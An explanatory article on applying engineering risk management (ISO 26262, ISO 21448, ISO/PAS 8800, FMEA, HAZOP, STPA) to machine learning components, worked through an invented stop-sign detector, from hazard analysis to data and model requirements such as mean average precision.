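# Combining classical risk management with machine learning workflows

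## What safety engineers do and what machine learning teams do

Risk management in engineering means finding out how a product could hurt someone, judging how likely and how severe the harm would be, and changing the product until the remaining risk is acceptable. In machine learning (ML), an algorithm fits a program to examples instead of a programmer writing the rules. Makers of cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices have practised risk management for decades, and they now want to put ML components into the same products. To do so, they have to combine two development processes that evolved separately. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) finds that the two professions differ in methods, standards and culture and have little contact with each other, and it ranks this above its other findings.

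An automated vehicle might have a forward-facing camera and an ML component, the detector, that checks each image for stop signs. When the detector reports a sign, the control software stops the vehicle at the junction. If the detector misses a sign, the vehicle may drive into crossing traffic.

### The safety process

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually cite as Guide 51, a guide for committees that draft safety standards. Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions. Guide 51 defines it more loosely as a "potential source of harm". Here, the hazard is a vehicle nearing a stop-controlled junction with no command to brake. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard (how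 often the vehicle meets stop signs), on whether a hazardous event occurs (how often it fails to brake at one), and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm (whether other drivers can still get out of the way).

Safety engineers first write down who will use the product, for what, and what misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Then they list the hazards over the product's whole life, including installation, repair and disposal. They estimate the risk from each hazard and compare it with the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. The National Academies observe that the same aircraft can have different tolerable risks in commercial and military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any airline passenger would today.

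When a risk is too high, the engineers set safety requirements for what the system must do, how well it must do it, and how a test will confirm this. They choose measures to reduce the risk and then estimate the risks again, because a measure against one hazard can create another. For example, a vehicle that brakes for anything red and octagonal will rarely miss a stop sign, but its unnecessary braking will make rear-end collisions more likely.

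ISO and IEC rank these measures in order of preference. Inherently safe design, which changes the product so that the hazard disappears or shrinks, comes first. Guards and protective devices come next, and information for users comes last. Design ranks first because a property of the design tends to stay in force, whereas even good guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may ignore a warning. For the vehicle, a design measure would be to confine it to routes without stop-controlled junctions. An emergency brake that reacts to crossing cars, regardless of the detector's output, would be a safeguard. A line in the manual telling the driver to watch for signs would be information, which ISO and IEC do not let a manufacturer substitute for design measures or guards. Retraining the detector on more images is formally a design change, but it lacks the durability for which design is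 ranked first, since the detector may still fail on the next unfamiliar sign.

The next steps are verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it is fit for its purpose in the real world. Some risk always remains, and whoever is responsible for the release has to accept it. In many industries the manufacturer justifies this decision in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After release, the manufacturer monitors the product for anomalies and wear, and the engineers return to their list of hazards when something unexpected happens. The order is much the same across industries; ISO/IEC (2019) give it for medical devices, from intended use through risk estimation and control to residual risk. Commercial aviation shows how low the remaining risk can be. The National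 Academies put the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly daily for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

Manufacturers can't afford to build every function with the greatest possible care, so engineers assign each safety function an integrity level, which sets how rigorously they must build it and, for hardware, how rarely it may fail. In functional safety generally, the part of safety that depends on electronics and software acting correctly, the safety integrity level (SIL) runs from 1 to 4. Traffic lights might need SIL 1, and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft SIL 4. Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262, whose first part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), defines four automotive levels (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D. According to a summary by the software vendor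 itemis, engineers determine the level by rating each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. The rating leaves out how often the function fails, because the level is meant to limit that frequency. A higher level brings stricter requirements for test coverage and for the independence of the people who verify the function.

The V-model sets the order of this work. A team moves down the left arm of the V from system requirements to the design of each part, then writes the code or builds the hardware at the point. It then moves up the right arm, testing the parts, the assembled subsystems and finally the whole system, each against the document at the same level on the left. The model depends heavily on documentation, because every test needs a document that defines what counts as passing. The aim is to catch mistakes early, because a mistake found late costs far more to correct than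 one found in the requirements. ISO 26262 uses the V-model as its reference process.

### The machine learning pipeline

An ML team starts with data and builds a model from it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) divides the ML pipeline into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, uses the same stages.

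For the stop-sign detector, data management means recording street scenes and paying annotators to draw a box around each sign and label it. The team then splits the images into training, test and verification data. It fits the model to the training data and, during development, scores each version on the test data to decide what to change. It keeps the verification data out of development and uses them only to check that the finished model meets its requirements. Many ML practitioners instead call the images that guide development "validation data" and the ones they hold back "test data", so their "validation" is easily confused with the safety engineer's. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a stage-by-stage method for arguing that an ML component is safe, places testing inside the model-learning stage and gives verification its own stage.

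Training is an optimisation. A neural network takes an image x and returns an output f(x; θ), where θ stands for its parameters, or weights, of which there may be millions or billions. A loss function ℓ measures how far that output lies from the correct label y. The training algorithm adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average loss over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

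The National Academies point out that training rarely brings the average loss on the training images to zero, and that even zero loss would guarantee nothing about performance on new images.

Teams seldom train only one model. They vary the network's structure, the training settings and the mix of data, score each candidate on the test data, and keep the best. This is efficient, but the winning score tends to overstate how well the model performs. Suppose a team trains fifty detectors, each with a true miss rate of 2 per cent, and tests each one on 1,000 stop signs. Each detector should miss about 20 signs, but the counts will vary by chance. If the detectors err independently, the best of the fifty will typically miss about 11, so the team will believe it has a miss rate of 1.1 per cent when the true rate is nearly double. Real candidates tend to fail on the same images, which reduces this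 bias but does not remove it. Verification data give an unbiased estimate for the chosen model only if nobody uses them to choose it. The National Academies want a separate team to collect the verification data.

Testing on held-out data does not help when all the data come from the same streets in the same summer. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can arise when the training data do not cover all of the operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which the system is to operate. The National Academies give the example of a model trained on clear photographs of stop signs, which would have trouble recognizing signs in harsh conditions. Using simulated images for rare and dangerous scenes also introduces a shift. The mix of cases can change too, so that once-rare situations become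 common, as happens when a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging model from a university hospital.

### Where the two processes disagree

In the V-model, each component has a written specification. According to the National Academies, the specification of an ML component is its set of training examples. Nobody can write down in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a stop sign, which is a large part of the reason for using ML. But no team can collect every possible image, so the specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the assumption that the correct output for an input between known examples lies between their outputs. The National Academies also observe that ML methodology mostly starts from existing data, whereas safety engineering requires teams to state what data to collect and how good it must be.

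Written specifications deserve less trust than this contrast suggests. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that much of what makes software fit for its purpose is tacit knowledge missing from the requirements, and that software engineers mostly settle for "good enough" in practice. She also gives an example of neglected data in a system with no learned model. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The firm had validated its code months earlier but treated the new file as mere data. Conventional developers can sometimes get away with checking data less closely than code, but a learned detector's behavior depends almost entirely on its data.

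The second source of friction is what engineers have to inspect. They can read code, trace each line to a requirement, and measure how much of it their tests exercise. One such measure in ISO 26262 is branch coverage, the percentage of a program's branches that run during a test. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows, so a handful of pictures can bring branch coverage close to 100 per cent while revealing almost nothing about how well the network works. The difference between a good detector and a bad one is in the weights. The closest ISO term is calibration data, which means parameter values that engineers apply after the software build, such as an engine's idle speed. An engineer can explain what an idle speed does and why it has its value, but nobody can do that for one weight among millions. The National Academies consider it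 impossible to find gaps and errors by inspecting the internals of a large network. A high integrity level therefore calls for software techniques that can check little of what determines a neural network's behaviour.

A team following the V-model settles its requirements, has a reviewer sign them off, and then builds. An ML team cannot know beforehand whether its data will yield the accuracy it needs, so it collects a first batch, trains, plots accuracy against the amount of data (a learning curve), estimates how much more to collect, and tries again. Each new training run can change how the detector handles images that it previously got right, so an approval covers little beyond one particular set of weights. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, judge that the V-model is reaching its limits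 and propose an iterative extension. However, developers of safety-critical systems were already moving towards shorter cycles for ordinary software, so iteration is not new to them.

Safety engineers and machine learning teams differ most sharply over what counts as good performance. In a hazard analysis, safety engineers look for rare cases with severe consequences. The loss function above is an average, so a model can lower it by doing slightly better on thousands of clear signs and much worse on a few dozen under snow. Machine learning engineers regard an error rate of 5 per cent as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The National Academies compare this with the failure rates below one in a billion that they associate with critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since a vehicle captures many successive images of the same sign and an error on one image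 need not mean a missed stop. Even so, the gap is so large that the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Suppose the vehicle fails to stop on three different days. On Monday a corroded connector cut the camera's signal. On Tuesday a programming error swapped the red and blue channels of the image. On Wednesday snow covered half the sign and the detector missed it, although the camera, wiring, processor and code all worked as designed.

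The connector and the programming error are faults, meaning that something broke or was built wrongly. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour caused by random hardware failures or by systematic failures, which stem from mistakes in design or development. It does not cover how well a fault-free system performs its task, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the hazard analysis, expressly excludes this nominal performance.

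The snow-covered sign exposes a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in what the detector's makers designed or trained it to do. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses such cases. It deals with specifications that don't cover a situation and components that perform too poorly in one, and ISO names systems that use machine learning as a particular concern. A second, identical camera protects the vehicle against the corroded connector but doesn't help with the snow if both cameras feed the same model, because the model will probably miss the sign in both images.

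The standards overlap. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault, but separates the two because they need different countermeasures. Learned components make that distinction harder to maintain. If annotators skipped the snow-covered signs because they were hard to label, they made a mistake in development, which resembles a systematic fault, but the result on the road is weak performance by a system in which nothing has broken. ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers insufficient outputs together with systematic errors and random hardware errors for AI elements in vehicles. ISO already lists it for revision, along with ISO 21448 and the hazard-analysis part of ISO 26262.

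## Finding hazards in a learned component and in the pipeline that produces it

A hazard analysis of the automated vehicle must identify snow-covered signs as well as corroded connectors as possible causes of failure. Machine learning changes little about the analysis at the level of the whole vehicle, because a vehicle that nears a stop-controlled junction without a command to brake is dangerous whether a neural network or a hand-written program reads the signs. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, checked this on an invented system for the US Navy, in which two robots deliver dangerous packages and a neural network recognises the recipient. They found no gaps in the usual procedure for deciding which functions matter for safety, since handing a package to a stranger is equally catastrophic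 however the recogniser works.

The resulting rating is harder to act on. Under the US military safety standard, a function that acts alone and can cause a catastrophe needs code-level analysis, which engineers cannot usefully perform on a trained network. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore want engineers to record whether conventional code could replace the learned function, and whether a person or a conventional device could check its output. If the engineers keep the learned function, they still have to find out why it might fail.

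### Three techniques and one detector

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. Engineers list the components or functions of a system, write down each way in which an item can fail, and trace the effect on the next level up, usually for one failure at a time. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales, which Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a trade guide, sets out. Severity (S) grades the consequence, occurrence (O) the likelihood of the failure, and detection (D) the chance of catching it before it reaches the customer, with a high score for failures that are hard to catch. The product is the risk priority number:

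RPN = S × O × D

The team works first on the rows with the highest product of severity, occurrence and detection scores. For the stop-sign detector, it might give a missed sign a severity of 10, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 7, since the detector gives no warning when it misses something. The product is 210. A false report of a sign might score 6, 5 and 4, for a product of 120. The team can write these rows in minutes, but the occurrence score of 3 still has no stated basis.

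Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1970s. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, each performing a function, and combines each node's attributes with guide words such as "no", "more", "part of", "other than" and "late". Each combination describes a possible deviation from what the designers intended. The team discusses whether the deviation could happen, what would cause it, what harm would follow and what would prevent it.

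An analyst can apply the guide words to the reports that the detector sends to the control software. "No report" is again the missed sign. "Other than" could mean that the detector takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. "Late" could mean that a correct report arrives when the vehicle can no longer stop in time. No accuracy score on still images would show this last failure.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent, then draw the control structure, which shows what each person or component commands and what feedback they use. A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when needed, it is given when it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The engineers list the unsafe cases for each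 command and look for scenarios that would cause them.

In the vehicle, the command is "brake", and the worst case is that the software doesn't issue it at the junction. In one scenario, the detector misses the sign. In another, the detector reports the sign in a single image, a passing lorry hides it in the next five, and the control software discards the report because its specification treats single-image reports as noise. The vehicle then drives into the junction even though the detector was right and the software followed its specification. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) argues for using a modified form of STPA in the development of every software product with an ML component, with language models drafting part of the analysis.

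| Technique | Starting point | Found in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part or function | Missed signs and false signs, in ranked order | Passes over accidents in which no part fails |
| HAZOP | Each node, combined with guide words | Late reports and confusion with other signs | Needs a stated design intent |
| STPA | Each command | A correct report that the software discards | Gives no ranking |

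All three techniques find the missed sign, but their other findings differ. An invented example cannot show which technique would find more on a real vehicle. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, consider HAZOP easier to carry out and to communicate than STPA, but that does not establish which of the two finds more.

### The pipeline as a production line

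Each of these analyses ends at the same entry, "the detector misses a sign." To find out why, engineers have to look at how the detector was produced. Manufacturers have long done this for physical products with a process FMEA, whose rows are the steps of a production line instead of the parts of the product. An ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety mentions process-level FMEA for ML but gives little guidance on how to do it.

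Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, divide the ML pipeline into eleven steps in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. The team requests data, collects them, ingests them into storage, validates them and preprocesses them. It then trains, tunes and analyses the model, deploys it, validates it on new data, and analyses feedback from use. For each step, the paper lists what can go wrong and a matching countermeasure. A downloadable template arranges these in the columns of an ordinary process FMEA, with guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", and leaves the scores for the team to fill in.

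Several rows of the template apply to the stop-sign detector. If a request for data is late, the team may train on images from the wrong season, and the countermeasure is to specify the season, weather and time of day in the request. Dirt on a lens can distort images without anyone noticing, so the team compares current readings with a stored baseline. Another row calls for an independently collected set of validation images. Models that keep learning on the road can acquire untested behaviour, so Schmitt and colleagues advise against enabling continued learning at all. They concede that ML specialists already know most of these measures, but say that specialists apply them piecemeal when a model's performance falls short, whereas a team using the template goes through them beforehand.

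Some of the countermeasures are poorly matched to their hazards. For data that arrive too late, the method proposes a data quality check, which would not make them arrive sooner. For inadequate feature engineering (the choice and construction of the model's input variables), it proposes documenting the transformations. None of the eleven steps is specifically for labelling, although an annotator's mistake passes straight into the model. Schmitt and colleagues call for a proof of concept to show the method's benefits in use.

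A year later, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) fixed part of this. It adds a step for constructing the ground truth, the labels or reward signals from which a model learns. It also adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, so that it can trace an error in the pipeline to a hazard on the road, such as a car crossing at a junction. New criteria for severity, occurrence and detection replace scales that had proved ambiguous for ML. The paper draws on applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot and describes the method as proven. That judgement comes from people who developed the method, and it would carry more weight if an outside team had used the template and counted the faults it caught.

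### HAZOP inside the pipeline and inside the network

Qi and colleagues start from HAZOP and go a level deeper than the ML FMEA. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. They analyse it at three levels: the system, the ML lifecycle (their term for the development process) and the inside of the model.

At the system level, the analysts work much as a chemical engineer would. They combine the guide word "no" with "action" to describe a vehicle that does nothing while the current pushes it off course. The cause may be missing camera data, and a second guidance system based on sound would help. The analysis also lists misclassification by the detector as one cause of a crash, but it cannot trace that cause much further at this level because the diagram of the vehicle doesn't include the annotators or the training data.

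At the lifecycle level, the nodes include data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of training settings and deployment. Some old guide words need a new meaning at this level, and some deviations need new guide words.

| Guide word | In a chemical plant | In the ML pipeline or model |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | A qualitative change | An incomplete definition or setting |
| Less | Too little of an additive | Too little data |
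| More | Too much of an additive | A large amount of data |
| Wrong | (new) | A wrong setting or data value |
| Invalid | (new) | Data that may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | (new) | An incomplete data value |
| Incapable | (new) | Data that nobody can label |
| Perturbed | (new) | Data that an attacker has altered |

At the labelling node, an annotator's mistake causes the hazard "wrong label", which leads to low prediction accuracy. The countermeasures are a sanity check of the labels and a minimum reliability for critical objects. "Incapable label" has the same effect but arises from incomplete data, so a more careful annotator would not help. If an annotator for the stop-sign detector overlooks a visible sign, the team can improve its instructions or add a second reader, but if snow hides the whole face of a sign, the team needs another source of information, such as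 a map. Qi and colleagues call these latent hazards because a wrong label cannot hurt anyone until a model trained on it steers a vehicle.

Inside the model, Qi and colleagues treat each layer of a small network as a node, and group the layers of a larger one into functional blocks. This level is the least convincing. Its entries include "imprecise extracting" of features, attributed to too few layers and remedied by adding more, and an unsuitable kernel size (the width of the image patch a layer processes at once). These are sensible notes on tuning a network, but they are linked only to "wrong outputs" in general, so an engineer can't tell from them which wrong outputs endanger anyone. Qi and colleagues do allow a team to stop before this level if it has already dealt with every hazard higher up.

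They also try to connect the levels so that an engineer can trace a cause upwards. One approach matches guide words, so "no localisation" in the pipeline becomes a candidate cause of "no action" in the vehicle. They acknowledge that this works only if the experts happen to choose the same words. The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events linked by conditional probabilities. Experts would have to supply those probabilities, and the ones in the published example are only illustrative.

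### Analysing a dataset before anyone collects it

Engineers can also apply hazard analysis to the data alone. Carter, Chan and colleagues propose this for aviation in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023). Approval of conventional aviation software depends partly on detailed written requirements. A learned component lacks these, so Carter and colleagues want evidence about the data to partly replace them.

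Their data FMEA takes as input the hazard assessment of the whole system, the requirements on the data and the plan for obtaining them. Each row is a feature, attribute or source of the data, for which the analyst records what could be wrong or absent, how that would affect the model, and which hazard would follow. As an example, they use CV-HAZOP, an existing catalogue for computer vision with 1,469 entries. Each entry records where in the scene or camera a problem arises, the guide word that describes it, and its consequence and risk.

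The team then compares its dataset with the list. An entry for the stop-sign detector might be a low sun directly behind the sign. If only a dozen of the 40,000 images show this, the team can collect more, generate synthetic ones, or place a requirement on another part of the vehicle. The team reports any remaining gap to the certification authority. Carter and colleagues want the analysis done before the team chooses its data sources, so that it can use the hazards to decide what data to collect.

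Nagy and Sivapragasam also ask whether corrupted inputs, such as a damaged message or a lost data field, could reach the model in use. If so, they ask whether the training data include such cases, whether the team can find or make enough of them, and whether artificial ones will resemble the real corruption. A team that trains only on clean recordings would have to answer that its training data include no such cases, however high its detector scored.

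Neither proposal includes a trial comparing the models of a team that analysed its data this way with those of a team that did not. Carter and colleagues offer theirs as a starting point for discussion, with probabilities to be added later if they can be obtained.

### Where the methods break

HAZOP and FMEA need parts with a stated purpose, such as those of a braking system, because a failure is a departure from that purpose. In a neural network, thousands of weights contribute to every output, and no specification defines what the fourth layer should do with a stop sign. An engineer can list "wrong feature extraction" as a failure of that layer but can judge whether the extraction is wrong only from the final output.

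Engineers can avoid the problem by treating the network as a single part. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an emergency braking system with a learned sign detector. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that works downwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The detector appears in the tree as one basic event with two possible states, confirming a sign that is not there or failing to confirm one that is. This event represents insufficient performance, and random hardware failures appear separately. The tree shows how the network's errors affect the system. To find the causes of those errors, engineers can examine the pipeline, whose steps, unlike the network's individual weights, have stated purposes. For example, an annotator's instructions specify what a correct label is.

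A different objection concerns occurrence scores. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI at all. Hardware engineers know the average time between failures of a part because they have watched many copies of it wear out. Software failures are systematic and recur whenever the same conditions do, so a search for random failures will miss the design flaws that cause them. FMEA also concentrates on single components and overlooks behaviour that emerges from the whole system, so Khlaaf would begin with a system-level framework.

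She is right about the numbers. The team has no record of worn-out detectors to help it decide whether to rate a missed sign 3 or 6, and the probability that a fault tree assigns to the detector is a limit on how often it may fail, not evidence of how often it does. The objection is weaker against a qualitative analysis, which aerospace guidance already allows for software. It is also weaker against a process FMEA, because a team can measure how often people make labelling errors. If a second annotator rechecks 2,000 signs and finds 30 mistakes, the team has an error rate of 1.5 per cent for that step, but it still does not know how many missed stops those mistakes will cause.

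*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for updating the estimate of risk while a system runs, and applies it to platoons of automated vehicles. Software compares incoming data with the training data and assigns a level of confidence to the model's output. A Bayesian network then combines this with the other causes of failure, so the estimate changes with the conditions instead of resting on a guess made once in a meeting. The method depends on how well unfamiliar data predicts wrong outputs, and a model can misread an image that looks ordinary.

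The arithmetic of the risk priority number is unsound even for hardware. The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 9 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily 1.8 times as bad. Suppose a missed sign scores 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and unnecessary braking scores 5, 4 and 5. The products are 90 and 100, so the team deals with unnecessary braking first. If the severity scale had been spaced differently, with the worse category numbered 12 instead of 9 but in the same place in the order, the products would be 120 and 100. The missed sign would then come first, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The product also hides differences, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 distinct results, and a rare fatal failure can tie with a frequent nuisance.

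The car industry has already moved away from multiplying FMEA scores. The handbook published jointly by American and German industry associations in 2019 instead assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority for action. The original ML FMEA template kept the risk priority number, which is the product of the scores. Better scoring criteria, such as those in the 2026 follow-up, help reviewers agree on a score, but the scores are still ranks rather than quantities. A team that uses the template would do better to address the most severe rows first, whatever their risk priority number.

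The hardest part of finding hazards is making the list complete. ISO 21448 uses the term triggering condition for a circumstance, such as snow on a sign, that sets off hazardous behaviour. Engineers can only list the conditions they think of, and Nagy and Sivapragasam count unpredictable corner cases among the reasons why learned functions are inherently less safe. A catalogue with 1,469 entries still contains only what computer-vision experts had thought of by the time they compiled it. Qi and colleagues aim to cover all potential hazards, but no procedure based on listing can guarantee that.

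Guide words at least make a team consider failures it has not already seen. STPA handles unforeseen causes better, because engineers can guard against a missing brake command without knowing every reason it might be missing. For example, an emergency brake that reacts to crossing cars protects the vehicle whether snow or something unforeseen hides the sign. However, the brake has triggering conditions of its own, so it reduces the unknown part of the problem but does not eliminate it.

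### Causes that accuracy scores hide

The strongest reason for an ML team to go through these tables is that some faults in the data also corrupt the score that should reveal them. For example, the annotators who skip snow-covered signs because they are hard to label might also label the verification data. Suppose that data contains 10,000 stop signs, 200 of them covered in snow, and the annotators skip 150 of those 200. If the detector misses all 200 snow-covered signs and 98 of the others, its true miss rate is 298 in 10,000, or about 3 per cent. But only 9,850 signs are labelled, and the detector misses 148 of them, so its measured miss rate is 1.5 per cent.

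The score is wrong by a factor of two, and labelling more images in the same way would not correct it. The error would also mislead the team when choosing between models. If a better detector found the 150 unlabelled signs, they would count as 150 false alarms, and the team might reject it. An engineer who reaches the labelling row and combines "part of" with "labels" has a reason to ask which signs the annotators left out. A second annotator could then find the omission by rechecking a few hundred winter images before the team trains another model.

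## Turning a hazard into requirements on a model and its data

A team learns from the hazard tables that its annotators may have skipped snow-covered signs, but not how many missed signs are acceptable or how many winter images to collect. In December 2024, ISO published guidance for car makers on setting such requirements. The document, ISO/PAS 8800, is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard.

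### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 mentions deep neural networks, as *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) points out. ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as tailoring or extending both standards for a vehicle's AI elements. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 with a model of what causes functional insufficiencies, from which engineers derive requirements and countermeasures. It also adds a safety lifecycle for AI and guidance on data management, testing, and what to do after release.

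ISO/PAS 8800 has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings. An engine controller that uses AI to optimise its own performance falls outside ISO 21448 but inside ISO/PAS 8800. For the same reason, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates the charge left in a battery.

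ISO/PAS 8800 contains no hazard analysis, leaving that to the engineers of the whole vehicle, and sets no general limits on error rates. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too changeable, for detailed requirements on processes or products, so each project has to justify its own. In June 2026 ISO began work on two technical reports that may make this easier, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. In October 2026 it registered the first two parts of a full standard, also numbered 8800: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements.

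In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example titled *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). Hawkins follows a traffic-sign detector through a chain of requirements, from the safety requirements of the vehicle to the verification of the model. He covers only functional insufficiencies and assumes that other engineers have dealt with hardware failures and systematic faults.

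| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Camera frames | Detect the sign in 95% of frames in which one stands within 80 metres |
| Camera frames | Keep false detections within a limit of 99% per frame |
| Position | Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
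| Model | Hold that score across listed ranges of weather, light, obscuration and damage |
| Data | Meet five requirements on relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness |

### From miles to frames

Hawkins does not specify the permitted number of misses, although it is the only number in the chain that refers directly to harm. Suppose the engineers permit one missed sign in 100,000 miles, or 0.01 per 1,000 miles, and the vehicle meets 50 stop signs in every 1,000 miles. The probability of missing any one sign must be at most 0.01 / 50 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

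Such a number is hard to derive. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to a driver in others. Hawkins assigns the task to an analysis in line with ISO 26262, which is an awkward fit because that standard does not cover misses by a fault-free detector.

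The detector processes successive camera images, called frames, rather than individual signs, and the same sign appears in many frames. The system architect therefore works out how many detections the decision software needs before it can act, and how far from the sign they must occur. The distance depends on the vehicle's top speed and its braking in the worst road conditions. Hawkins concludes that the detector must detect the stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

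A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) covers 80 metres in 4 seconds. At 30 frames per second, the camera takes 120 frames on the way. If the detector misses the sign in 5 per cent of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability that it misses the sign in all 120 is

0.05¹²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵⁶

Even if the software needs ten detections within the first 20 frames, it will fail to get them for only about one sign in two billion.

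Now suppose the errors are fully correlated within a sign, so the detector finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame they appear in and misses the other sign in all of its frames. It still detects signs in 95 per cent of frames and meets the requirement. But at 50 signs per 1,000 miles, it misses 2.5 signs over that distance, which is 250 times the number permitted above.

Real detectors lie between these extremes, because a change in size and angle can let the model detect a sign it missed earlier, while snow, faded paint or a branch stays in place for the whole approach. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which uses video of railway signals, treats the images in one sequence as dependent because they are so close in time and look so similar. The percentage of frames cannot show where a detector lies between the extremes.

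The requirement also gives every frame the same weight. Braking gently from 20 metres per second, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 67 metres. Only the first 20 of the 120 frames leave room for such a stop, and the sign is smallest in those frames. A better requirement would count approaches to signs. The decision software would have to receive at least ten detections before the vehicle is 67 metres from the sign, and could fall short at no more than one stop sign in 5,000. Testing this takes thousands of different signs, and working out how many are needed for statistical confidence is a separate problem.

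The limit on false detections has a different weakness, which is that it can be read in two ways. Hawkins includes the limit because unnecessary braking can provoke sudden overtaking as well as rear-end collisions. Where there is no stop sign on the planned path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must report no stop sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames, or that it must not report one with a confidence above 99 per cent.

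The two readings require different tests and could lead a team to approve different detectors. Under the first, the team counts frames with false detections, and a rate just under 1 per cent still permits about 18 a minute at 30 frames per second. The tracking software can discard these if they are scattered, but they matter if they come in a row from one red advertising board. Under the second, the team checks confidence scores, and a detector could pass while reporting a non-existent sign in every frame with 98 per cent confidence. The first reading fits the wording of the 95 per cent requirement better and is probably the intended one, but a safety engineer and an ML engineer could still sign the same document with different tests in mind.

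### Three requirements in one score

To develop a model, the ML team needs a metric it can compute on labelled images. Hawkins chooses mean average precision (mAP), which reflects missed signs, false detections and location accuracy together, and requires a value of at least 0.90.

A detector returns boxes, each with a class, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. Evaluation software compares each box with the one that an annotator drew, using intersection over union (IoU):

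IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and separate boxes an IoU of 0. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, describe how average precision builds on this. A box counts as a true positive (TP) if its IoU with a real sign exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, and no more confident box has already matched that sign. Every other box is a false positive (FP), and a sign without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

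precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of signs that the detector finds. Ignoring reports below a confidence cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. The average precision for a class of sign is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted over every cut-off. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions of all the classes.

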